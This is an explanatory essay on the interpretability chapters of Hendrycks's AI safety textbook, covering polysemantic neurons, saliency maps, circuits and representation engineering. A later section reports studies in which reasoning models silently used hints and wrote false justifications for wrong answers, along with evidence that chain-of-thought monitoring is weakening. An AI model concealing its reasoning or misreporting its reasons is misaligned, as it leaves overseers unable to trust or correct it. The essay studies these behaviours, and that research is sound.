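# Transparency and interpretability in Dan Hendrycks's textbook Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society

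## The textbook and its account of why deep networks are opaque

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. It covers the large-scale risks of artificial intelligence and draws on computer science, engineering, economics, biology and philosophy. The publisher, CRC Press, recommends it to advanced undergraduates and postgraduates, though according to the preface, readers need no background in AI. Hendrycks posted the full text to the preprint server arXiv on 1 November 2024 and a revision two weeks later. The print edition has a 2025 copyright date, and the text is also free to read on the book's website.

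Hendrycks discusses transparency in two places. Chapter 3, on the safety of single AI systems, has a long passage (print pages 118 to 127) on why modern AI systems are hard to understand and what researchers have tried to do about it. Chapter 4, on safety engineering, has a short passage (pages 192 to 193) on transparency as a principle of safe design, which holds that people should know enough about a system to interact with it safely. Hendrycks also uses "transparency" for the research in chapter 3 on how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. Most of the field calls this interpretability research.

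Section numbers differ between the print and web editions. The web edition, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, numbers each chapter's opening page as a section, so the safe design principles are in section 4.3 in print and 4.4 online. The chapter 3 passage is in section 3.2 in both editions because the printed chapter also starts with a numbered introduction.

### Neurons, weights and activations

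These systems are neural networks, which consist of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25 and a bias of −0.4. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 2, it outputs 0.6. Given 0, 1 and 2, the sum is −0.9, so it outputs zero. The weights, which the network learned in training, are the same in both cases, while the outputs, called activations, change with the input.

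Neurons sit in layers, each feeding the next, and a deep network has many layers. Hendrycks's example is a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and puts out ten, one for each possible digit. With two layers in between, and leaving out the biases, the whole network is

W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁x))

where x is the image, each W is a table of weights and g is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the tables until the outputs are mostly right.

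### Learned, not written

Researchers call deep networks black boxes, by which Hendrycks means systems that people can understand only through their inputs and outputs. He compares them to human beings, whose behavior we see but whose brain activity we mostly do not, though he grants that the comparison is imperfect because a network's weights and activations are much easier to observe than brain activity. Anyone who has the network's file can print all of them. Opacity (Hendrycks writes "opaqueness") means that people can record these inner workings but cannot understand them.

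Hendrycks says deep networks are opaque because they learn for themselves how to turn inputs into outputs, whereas people write ordinary software. A programmer who needs a sum writes a function and names it "add", so the next reader can tell what it does, but training produces no such labels.

This is right but slightly too broad, because many learned models are readable. Elsewhere in the book, Hendrycks describes a model that predicts house prices from features such as size and location. Anyone can understand the weights of a simple model like that, because a person chose size as an input and the weight for size is attached to it. Deep learning differs, he explains in chapter 2, because the network also learns its own intermediate quantities. These middle layers make the network opaque, because training determines both what to measure and how much it counts.

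### Eigenfaces

Hendrycks next argues that the problem predates deep learning and also occurs outside it. His example is principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that describes data by the directions along which they vary most. Turk and Pentland (1991) applied it to photographs of faces in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*.

They treat an image as one long list of pixel values, so that a picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a single point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. They average all the training faces and subtract the average from each. Then they look for the direction u₁ along which the remaining differences have the greatest variance, then for the direction u₂ with the greatest variance among those perpendicular to u₁, and so on. Each direction is itself a list of pixel values, so one can display it as a picture, and it looks like a ghostly face: hence "eigenface". Any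 training face is then exactly

face = average face + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where each weight w says how much of that eigenface to add or take away. (These weights describe one face, and have nothing to do with the weights of a neural network.) A few terms go a long way. In earlier work that Turk and Pentland describe, about 40 eigenfaces reproduced a set of 115 faces with pixel errors of around 2 percent.

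The formula is complete and exact, yet no one can say what most of its parts mean. Hendrycks notes that one eigenface might capture lighting and another facial hair, but that most match no clear facial feature, and that even a good guess is hard to verify as a full description. The method looks for directions of high variance, which need not match human categories. If the bearded men in a training set also happened to sit in dimmer light, a single eigenface could easily mix beard and shadow. The formula's exactness doesn't help us choose between descriptions either. If we replace u₁ and u₂ with their sum and their difference, suitably rescaled, we can reconstruct every face just as exactly, with different weights. The formula is right about the space the eigenfaces span, but this doesn't imply that any single axis of that space stands for something.

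Hendrycks takes this as a sign of how hard the problem must be for deep networks, which seems fair if the problem is working out what a system's components mean. But Turk and Pentland could understand how the eigenface system would behave without having a name for any eigenface. They knew from the mathematics that many images that look nothing like a face would get the same weights as some real person's face, so they had the system check how far each image lay from the space of faces.

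### Neurons with several meanings

The neurons of a deep network may be better units than eigenfaces. For image models, researchers can test this with feature visualization, which produces an artificial image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The method in *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, starts from random noise. A computer works out which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. The process resembles training, except that it changes the image instead of the network.

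Without further constraints, the resulting image is fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but is meaningless to a human viewer. The researchers therefore penalize sharp differences between neighboring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly at every step to favor patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes. A stronger constraint forces the image to resemble real photographs, but then it becomes unclear which parts came from the network and which from the constraint.

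Even a clean image can be misleading. One visualization in *Feature Visualization* looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also built networks whose feature visualizations show arbitrary patterns they chose, so the method offers little protection against someone who wants to hide what a network does.

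Used with care, feature visualization finds neurons that make sense, such as one that activates only when an image contains dog ears. It also finds polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Olah and his co-authors show one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more from an image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and the other responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

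Hendrycks's own example is a neuron picked at random from an image model, shown with its feature visualization and the photographs that activate it most. He thinks many of the photographs contain text to do with travel or movement, "but it's hard to be sure." Picking the neuron at random was a good choice, since hand-picked examples would make the method look better than it is. But one neuron isn't enough to show how common the problem is, and a neuron that puzzles us may have a single meaning we have failed to guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behavior with respect to both. The photographs can provide evidence only about the first condition.

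The evidence on how common such neurons are comes from other work, which supports Hendrycks. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states that most neurons in modern language models are polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads many properties over shared neurons, perhaps reserving a few neurons for the most important or frequent properties.

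The eigenfaces suggest a further reason. Wherever a network's operations are linear, it can store a property along any direction in the space of activations, and nothing in the mathematics favors a direction that matches a single neuron. Only the nonlinear function, which acts on neurons one at a time, favors such a match. Changing that function should therefore change how readable the neurons are. *Softmax Linear Units* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), which Hendrycks cites for polysemantic neurons, reports that a new activation function substantially raised the share of neurons that human judges could interpret, with little or no loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues also saw signs that some of the gain came from making other properties harder to find. Even so, the opacity of neurons depends partly on how the network is designed, which Hendrycks does not mention.

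### Complex systems

The last and most general part of Hendrycks's argument is that neural networks are complex systems, like brains, and there are limits to how well anyone can understand such systems. Opacity in machine learning may be a special case of those limits.

Hendrycks makes the full argument in chapter 5. People usually understand a system either by tracing its mechanism part by part, as with a bicycle, or by averaging over a huge number of parts, as physicists do for the temperature of a gas. Neither method works for a complex system, because its parts depend on one another too much for averaging and in too tangled a way for tracing. Hendrycks defines a complex system as one of many interconnected components, with features that nobody can, in practice, derive by studying the components in isolation.

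He then argues that networks fit the description. Researchers generally find that many neurons each contribute a little to detecting any one property, and that a single neuron helps detect many properties. So we generally can't explain how a network recognizes a cat by finding one neuron for ears, another for whiskers and another for paws, and then adding them up. The nonlinear functions add to the difficulty because they prevent us from combining the layers into one. Without them, W₃W₂W₁ would multiply out into one table of weights, and a network of any depth would reduce to a single layer.

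The appeal to complexity is somewhat circular. In chapter 3, Hendrycks explains that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, and in chapter 5 he cites the difficulty of explaining them as evidence that they are complex. This doesn't defeat the argument, because he also has independent evidence of complexity, such as abilities that appear suddenly as networks grow. But calling networks complex explains less than the details about shared neurons and nonlinear functions, which would count just as much without the label.

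More importantly, the "limit" is less firm than chapter 3 suggests. In chapter 5 Hendrycks allows that complexity can lie in our understanding of a system rather than in the system itself. Gases once looked intractable, and it took decades to derive their behavior from that of molecules. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, seemed hopelessly complex until physicists took pairs of electrons, rather than single electrons, as the basic unit. No one yet knows whether networks have an equivalent of the electron pair, but interpretability researchers have moved on from single neurons to other units, chiefly directions in the space of activations. The complex-systems argument is a good reason to expect the search to be hard, but on Hendrycks's own account it doesn't follow that the search must fail.

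### Does opacity make behavior unpredictable?

The opacity of deep networks matters even to someone who only wants a system that works. Hendrycks writes that we cannot make sense of a model's activations and "as a result" cannot reliably predict its behavior on new inputs.

The inference does not hold as stated, because engineers routinely predict the behavior of opaque systems by testing them. Chapter 2 describes the standard procedure, which is to test the model on data that was not used to train it. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images right, its accuracy on further images from the same source is very probably between 93 and 97 percent, however it works internally. Hendrycks also observes on page 129 that average performance follows "smooth and predictable scaling laws". These formulas relate a model's average error to its size and the amount of its training data,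 and they let developers estimate how well a model will perform before building it.

Understanding a system also does not guarantee that we can predict it. Chapter 5 includes a one-line equation for the size of an animal population, xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ), where x is the population as a fraction of its maximum and r is its growth rate. Every term has a clear meaning, but once r passes about 3.57, even a tiny error in the starting value can ruin a long-range forecast. The eigenfaces, by contrast, have obscure parts but well-understood behavior.

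A better argument rests on the word "reliably". Hendrycks distinguishes tasks that a model solves well enough to be useful despite its errors from tasks that it solves reliably enough for safety-critical use. Testing is good at establishing the first kind of performance but struggles with the second, partly because ruling out rare failures takes so many tests. If a model passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails no more than about once in a thousand cases. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million tests without a failure. These figures also assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, so they don't account for a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model to appear only on a rare trigger, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects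 a test.

Scaling laws let a developer forecast the next model's average error quite well, but not whether the model will be capable of a particular dangerous task. Hendrycks explains on page 129 that the average changes smoothly because it combines many separate abilities, each of which may appear abruptly.

Because deep networks are opaque, engineers have to rely mostly on tests. With a bridge or an ordinary program, they can also reason from its construction to cases they have not tested. Relying on tests is tolerable for a photo-sorting app, but much less so where a single failure would be a disaster or where the inputs that matter most are ones nobody has thought to try.

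## Explanations and saliency maps, and why the book distrusts them

When tests are not enough, an obvious next step is to ask for an explanation of what a model did. Hendrycks lists three virtues an explanation could have. It could have predictive power, helping people anticipate the model's behavior in new situations. It could be faithful, accurately reflecting the internal workings that produced the behavior. It could also be simple enough for people to understand.

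It is hard for an explanation to be faithful, simple, and useful for predicting the model's outputs all at once. A printout of every weight and activation is perfectly faithful, and a reader could in principle calculate the outputs from it, but it isn't simple. "The model saw a dog" is simple but gives us almost no help in predicting how the model will classify the next photograph. Hendrycks accepts that any simplification loses some information and asks only that it not lose too much.

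He also expects faithful explanations to predict better because they track the real mechanism. They often will, but a faithful account of one answer (say, that the model copied it from a note in the question) may be useless for predicting answers to questions without a note. Engineers can also often predict an opaque system's behavior from tests alone, without knowing its mechanism.

Hendrycks also describes a more permissive view, in which an explanation is any useful extra information that accompanies the output. It could be background knowledge, an observation about the input, or a prediction that a specific change to the input would change the output. He thinks such information can help but can also mislead. The risk seems smallest for predictions, because people can test them much more easily than an account of the program's reasons. If a program rejects a loan application and reports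 that it would have approved the same applicant with a higher income, anyone with access to the program can enter a higher income and run it again.

### Confabulation in people

Hendrycks calls an explanation a confabulation if it is not faithful to what really gave rise to the behavior, however plausible it sounds. His clearest example is the split-brain patient, whose cerebral hemispheres process information separately because surgeons have cut the connection between them. Researchers showed written instructions to a patient's right hemisphere, which cannot speak. The patient carried them out, and the researchers then asked the left hemisphere, which can speak, for the reason. It had no access to the instructions and supplied a plausible but wrong explanation. (Hendrycks says the researchers showed the instructions to only one eye. Each eye in fact sends signals to both hemispheres, so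 what matters is the side of the visual field on which the words appear.)

His other example, the mock jury, is shakier. Hendrycks writes that mock juries tend to be more lenient with attractive defendants, all else being equal, and that jurors almost never mention attractiveness when explaining their decisions. He cites Patry's *Attractive but Guilty* (2008), which found that the effect of a defendant's looks depends on whether the jurors deliberate. Researchers disagree about what deliberation does. MacCoun (1990), in *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, mentions a 1978 finding by Kaplan and Miller that it can eliminate such biases. In MacCoun's own experiment, looks influenced the mock jurors only after they had deliberated, when their judgments of the attractive defendant shifted toward acquittal.

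The effect of attractiveness also depends on the crime. In an experiment that its researchers describe on Medical Xpress (2024), people rated more attractive men as less guilty of murder but more guilty of sexual assault, and looks made no difference for robbery. All the effects were small. Across the experimental literature, attractive defendants have an advantage on average but not for every crime, so the book's claim is defensible only as a rough generalization.

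Even a large difference in verdicts would support only half of the example. A juror who sees one defendant cannot know how they would have judged a better-looking one, and researchers can see the influence only by comparing groups. Researchers catch language models confabulating the same way. They ask the same question with and without something that might sway the answer, then read the explanation.

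### Confabulation in language models

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step, which is far easier for people to read than its activations. If the model gets a math problem wrong, a reader can often find the faulty step. But the model may not have reached its answer by the steps it wrote down.

Hendrycks illustrates this with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman. In his telling, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (a), and it learned to choose (a) every time. When it had to explain its answers to questions where (a) was wrong, it gave plausible but false arguments for (a) and left out the real reason.

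The influence was in the prompt, the text given to the model with the question, so the mention of fine-tuning is a mistake. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment that added biasing text suggesting a particular answer. The added text shifted the models' outputs, but their reasoning never referred to it.

The correction makes the result more troubling. If training had caused the bias, we could hardly expect the model's explanations to mention it, because a model has no access to a record of its training. We don't expect people to know which childhood events shaped their tastes either. But the cause was in the prompt, and the model's explanations still gave other reasons.

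### Do reasoning models mention what influenced them?

Since the book appeared, developers have turned to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The AI company Anthropic adapted Turpin and colleagues' method to two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer (A), or a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity was not the reason for the omissions.

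Anthropic also tried to make Claude's written reasoning more faithful by rewarding correct answers to hard math and coding problems, hoping that Claude would rely more on that reasoning. Faithfulness rose at first and then leveled off, at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Often they wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

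Later measurements with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gave quite different results, at least for the thinking text before the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that R1 acknowledged hints in 95.5 percent of its thinking texts, far above the 39 percent Anthropic found. Grading may account for part of the gap. Researchers usually have another language model decide whether a text acknowledges the hint, and two judges can score the same texts very differently. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more trustworthy than any one percentage.

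In these newer studies, the biggest gap is between the thinking text and the final answer. *Lie to Me* reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 percent of them the model acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text, and in 11.8 percent it did so nowhere. The split-brain analogy doesn't fit the larger group, because the patient's left hemisphere never had the true reason, whereas these models had written it down before leaving it out of the answer. Hendrycks's definition of confabulation covers both groups, but they need different remedies, since reading the thinking text reveals the hint's influence only in the larger group.

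*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Hendrycks's account of simplicity gives this some support, since every readable explanation leaves something out. A model might reason exactly as written and use the hint only to choose between two options that still looked equally good. The argument is much weaker when the chain of thought contains a long case for a wrong answer that the model chose because of the hint.

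Models also reason unfaithfully without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents cases in which models reach an answer by an illogical shortcut and don't acknowledge it. The researchers had the models grade their own reasoning in a separate session to see whether they could recognize these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 cases that people had verified, which the researchers take as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so flagging all 13 is weak evidence of awareness.

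A chain of thought can be useful for safety without being a complete explanation, because it only has to reveal enough for a monitor to notice that something is wrong. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend this kind of monitoring as an imperfect but promising addition to other safety methods. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, so he evidently thinks models' explanations are worth monitoring even though he distrusts them. *Monitoring Monitorability* supports the recommendation, reporting that monitors do better when they can read the chain of thought than when they see only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor.

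Korbak and colleagues also warned that the opportunity might not last, and the evidence from late 2026 bears them out.

 

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models reason without writing it down and how far they can control what their chains of thought contain. Models that predict text better are also better at unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over their chains of thought. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models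 before release, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### How a saliency map works

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input, usually an image, that supposedly matter most to a model's output. It doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. Hendrycks attributes the popularity of these maps partly to how striking they look.

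To make the simplest kind, a computer runs an image x through the network and takes the score S(x) for one class, such as "dog". It then works backward through the layers to find how much the score would change if each pixel value changed very slightly. The result is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which has one number for each pixel value. The computer typically drops the minus signs, rescales the numbers and displays them as an image, in which the bright pixels are those to which the score is most sensitive.

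Sensitivity is not quite the same as importance. The neuron from the earlier example, with weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25 and a bias of −0.4, outputs zero for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Tiny changes to the inputs leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero for all three. Yet the second input keeps the neuron off, and setting it to zero raises the output to 0.1.

Researchers have devised many variants. Some multiply the gradient by the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one, x̄, to the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

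E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop discards negative values during backpropagation, which produces cleaner maps. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer, so it highlights regions rather than individual pixels. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map.

### Testing the maps on networks that have learned nothing

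The book's case against saliency maps rests on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. So they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorized the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

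The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed, with maps that hardly changed as the network lost its learned weights. (An erratum corrected the paper's original claim that Guided Backprop was completely invariant.) Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The original pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost as soon as the randomization began, but with the signs removed, the bird in a test photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

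Adebayo and colleagues attribute much of this to the image itself. When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the shape of the input shows through even if the gradient is random. They also analyzed a small network with one layer of image filters and found that its gradient picks out edges, because the pattern of active neurons at an edge differs from the pattern in the uniform areas around it. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A viewer who already expects the model's output to depend on the dog in an image will mistake the dog's outline for an explanation.

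This is a good reason not to judge a map by its looks, but it doesn't fully support Hendrycks's claim that saliency maps are "largely bias-confirming" and usually say nothing useful about how a model works. Some popular methods do produce similar maps for random networks, as he says, but the plain gradient does not. For a simple linear model, the gradient equals the weights, so it must depend on them. The experiments compared maps with one another and did not measure whether using them makes people more biased. Adebayo and colleagues hoped to encourage better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Still, passing their tests shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it helps anyone understand the model.

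Later work has questioned the failures as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a standard image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network ought to rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because nothing else is there. Two similar maps could then both be right, so we could not judge the method by their similarity.

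To get around this, they built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image contained one object from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided Backprop's maps for the trained network marked only the espresso, while those for a random network marked both objects. The plain gradient did equally well. One such case is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the model. But the tasks were simple and purpose-built, and they don't show that its maps are informative for ordinary photographs.

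Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the randomization tests but think the tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer version to a new image classifier and treats the low similarity of the maps as evidence that they highlight the regions the model uses. The test can't establish this, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. To check the pixels, researchers need to know which ones the model should use, as they did with the espresso and the baboon, but nobody knows this for most photographs.

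## Mechanistic interpretability and representation engineering

A saliency map relates a model's output to its input without explaining the computation in between. The other two approaches in Hendrycks's textbook study that computation. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers work from the bottom up, looking for small parts of a model that they can understand and then combining them to explain larger parts. Representation engineering works from the top down. Researchers choose a concept, such as honesty, find how the model represents it, and then read or change that representation without explaining all the computation that produces it.

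### Features

The basic unit of the bottom-up approach is the feature, a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a describable property of the input. Hendrycks imagines a "this is in Paris" feature in a language model. The activations for "Eiffel Tower" might point roughly in this direction, and those for "Coliseum" might point away from it. If the activations for "Statue of Liberty" also pointed in this direction, researchers would need a different label for the feature.

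A feature can be readable even when no neuron is. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that property A produces the activations (0.8, 0.6) and property B produces (0.6, −0.8). (Activations can be negative wherever the network hasn't just applied a function that removes negative values.) Both neurons respond to both properties, so both are polysemantic. An input that contains A at strength 2 and B at strength 1 produces

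2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.2, 0.4)

and neither number means much alone. To project this onto A's direction, we multiply the matching entries and add: 2.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2. The same calculation for B gives 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1. The projections recover both strengths exactly.

It works this well because the two directions are perpendicular, and two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions. A network with more properties than neurons has to use overlapping directions. If our layer stored a third property along (1, 0), A alone at strength 1 would give that property a false reading of 0.8. Researchers also don't know the directions in advance, and Hendrycks points out that the number of possible combinations of neurons is enormous.

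The best-known tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder, which Hendrycks's passage doesn't mention. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from z. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimizes as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. Each entry of z has its own direction in the layer, and researchers hope that these directions are readable features. Nobody tells the autoencoder which properties to look for, so people or another language model have to label the directions afterward.

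### A circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a computation in the network that produces later features from earlier ones. If an image model has features for dog ears, snouts and tails in one layer and a dog feature in the next, the dog feature may well combine the earlier ones. Researchers can check this by examining the weights.

Hendrycks's real example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm can find it by listing the names so far, removing any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left.

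Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does something similar with 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Duplicate-token heads signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Of the four other classes of heads, two help detect the repetition, one lowers the right answer's score, and one takes over when the name movers fail.

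To find these heads, the researchers worked backward from the model's output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output, along chosen paths, with the output that head produced for a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, that head had been supplying information the model needed. They measured the preference as the difference between the two names' scores, which averaged 3.56.

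In the simplest test, the researchers switched off every head outside the circuit by fixing each at its average output, and 87 percent of the preference remained. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer did about as well, so passing this test doesn't show that a circuit is complete. The researchers then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. The results stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. However, a targeted search found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original preference, so the model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

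The most useful test was a prediction that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for ordinary sentences and 0.4 percent when the extra mention was of John. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

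Even for ordinary sentences, the circuit explains only the choice between two names. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of cases, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets only 79.7 percent of such prompts right. The most likely reason is that it sometimes ranks another word above both names.

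The evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from replacing activations, so Hendrycks is mostly wrong to write that it was "directly derived from the model weights", which he thinks makes it more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues did use the weights to check that the name movers copy names in general. They multiplied early activations for each name by a head's weights, and the name was among the top five words over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. But they skipped similar checks of the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. Their circuit also connects attention heads, whereas Hendrycks defines a circuit as connecting features.

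The difference matters because experiments on activations cover only the kinds of sentence the researchers tried, here 15 templates. When "Mary" appears twice, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover. Still, changing a head and watching the output change is much better evidence than finding an algorithm that gives the same answers as the model.

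### Starting from the concept

Hendrycks takes the top-down approach from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a paper he co-wrote. He compares it to neuroscience, where researchers linked Wernicke's area to speech comprehension without a detailed account of the brain's neurons.

To find a direction for honesty, the researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "dishonest". They record the activations for each prompt and subtract one set from the other, then use principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences. This analysis normally subtracts the average, which would remove any shift that all the pairs share, so the researchers flip the sign of every other difference beforehand.

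One pair of prompts and two neurons are enough to illustrate representation reading. Suppose the activations are (4, 3) for the honest prompt and (1, −1) for the dishonest one. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto v is 4.8 for the honest prompt and −0.2 for the dishonest one. A new statement with activations (2, 0) has a projection of 1.2, which is closer to that of the dishonest prompt.

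For representation control, the researchers change the activations and then let the rest of the network run. Adding 2v turns (2, 0) into (3.2, 1.6), which scores 3.2 and is closer to the honest case. Subtracting 1.2v gives (1.28, −0.96), which scores zero, so the activation has no component along v for the rest of the network to use.

Using their honesty direction, Zou and colleagues could tell with over 90 percent accuracy whether they had instructed the model to be honest or dishonest, in examples they had not used to find the direction. They also found directions for truthfulness and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 models chose the right answer 32.3 percent of the time on average. When the researchers took the answer with the highest truthfulness reading, accuracy rose to between 56.8 and 60.7 percent, depending on which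 examples they had used to find the direction. Asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised accuracy to 47.2 percent, about half as large an improvement.

Control also worked. The simplest method, adding a fixed direction, helped least, raising the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9 to 42.4 percent. Recomputing the direction for each question raised it to 54 percent but took over three times as much computation.

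Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often knew the right answer and were being dishonest. The results show that the activations contain information about the right answer, but they don't show that the model believes one thing and says another, since a network can contain information that it never uses to choose an answer.

### Hendrycks's case against working from the bottom up

In the book, Hendrycks worries that even if we understood each of a trillion neurons, we might be unable to combine the pieces into an understanding of the whole model. He also suspects that models use vast numbers of partial concepts and intuitions that simple mechanisms can't capture. Yet he describes both approaches as "valuable to explore" in his table of research areas on page 174.

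Hendrycks was more critical of mechanistic interpretability in May 2025. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend putting fewer resources into it and planning on the assumption that it will fail, though they don't want all such research to stop. They prefer representation engineering.

Their main new argument is about compression. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, we probably wouldn't need such a large model. Any short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

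This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is much weaker against explaining one behavior at a time, because the algorithm Wang and colleagues described fits in a sentence and still helped them find a new kind of error in the model. The argument also applies at least as strongly to representation engineering, since a single honesty direction leaves out even more than a circuit of 26 heads. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reply that complex systems often have regularities at a higher level, which is why meteorologists don't need to track every molecule. But we can't assume that honesty is one of those regularities, and high-level rules also have exceptions.

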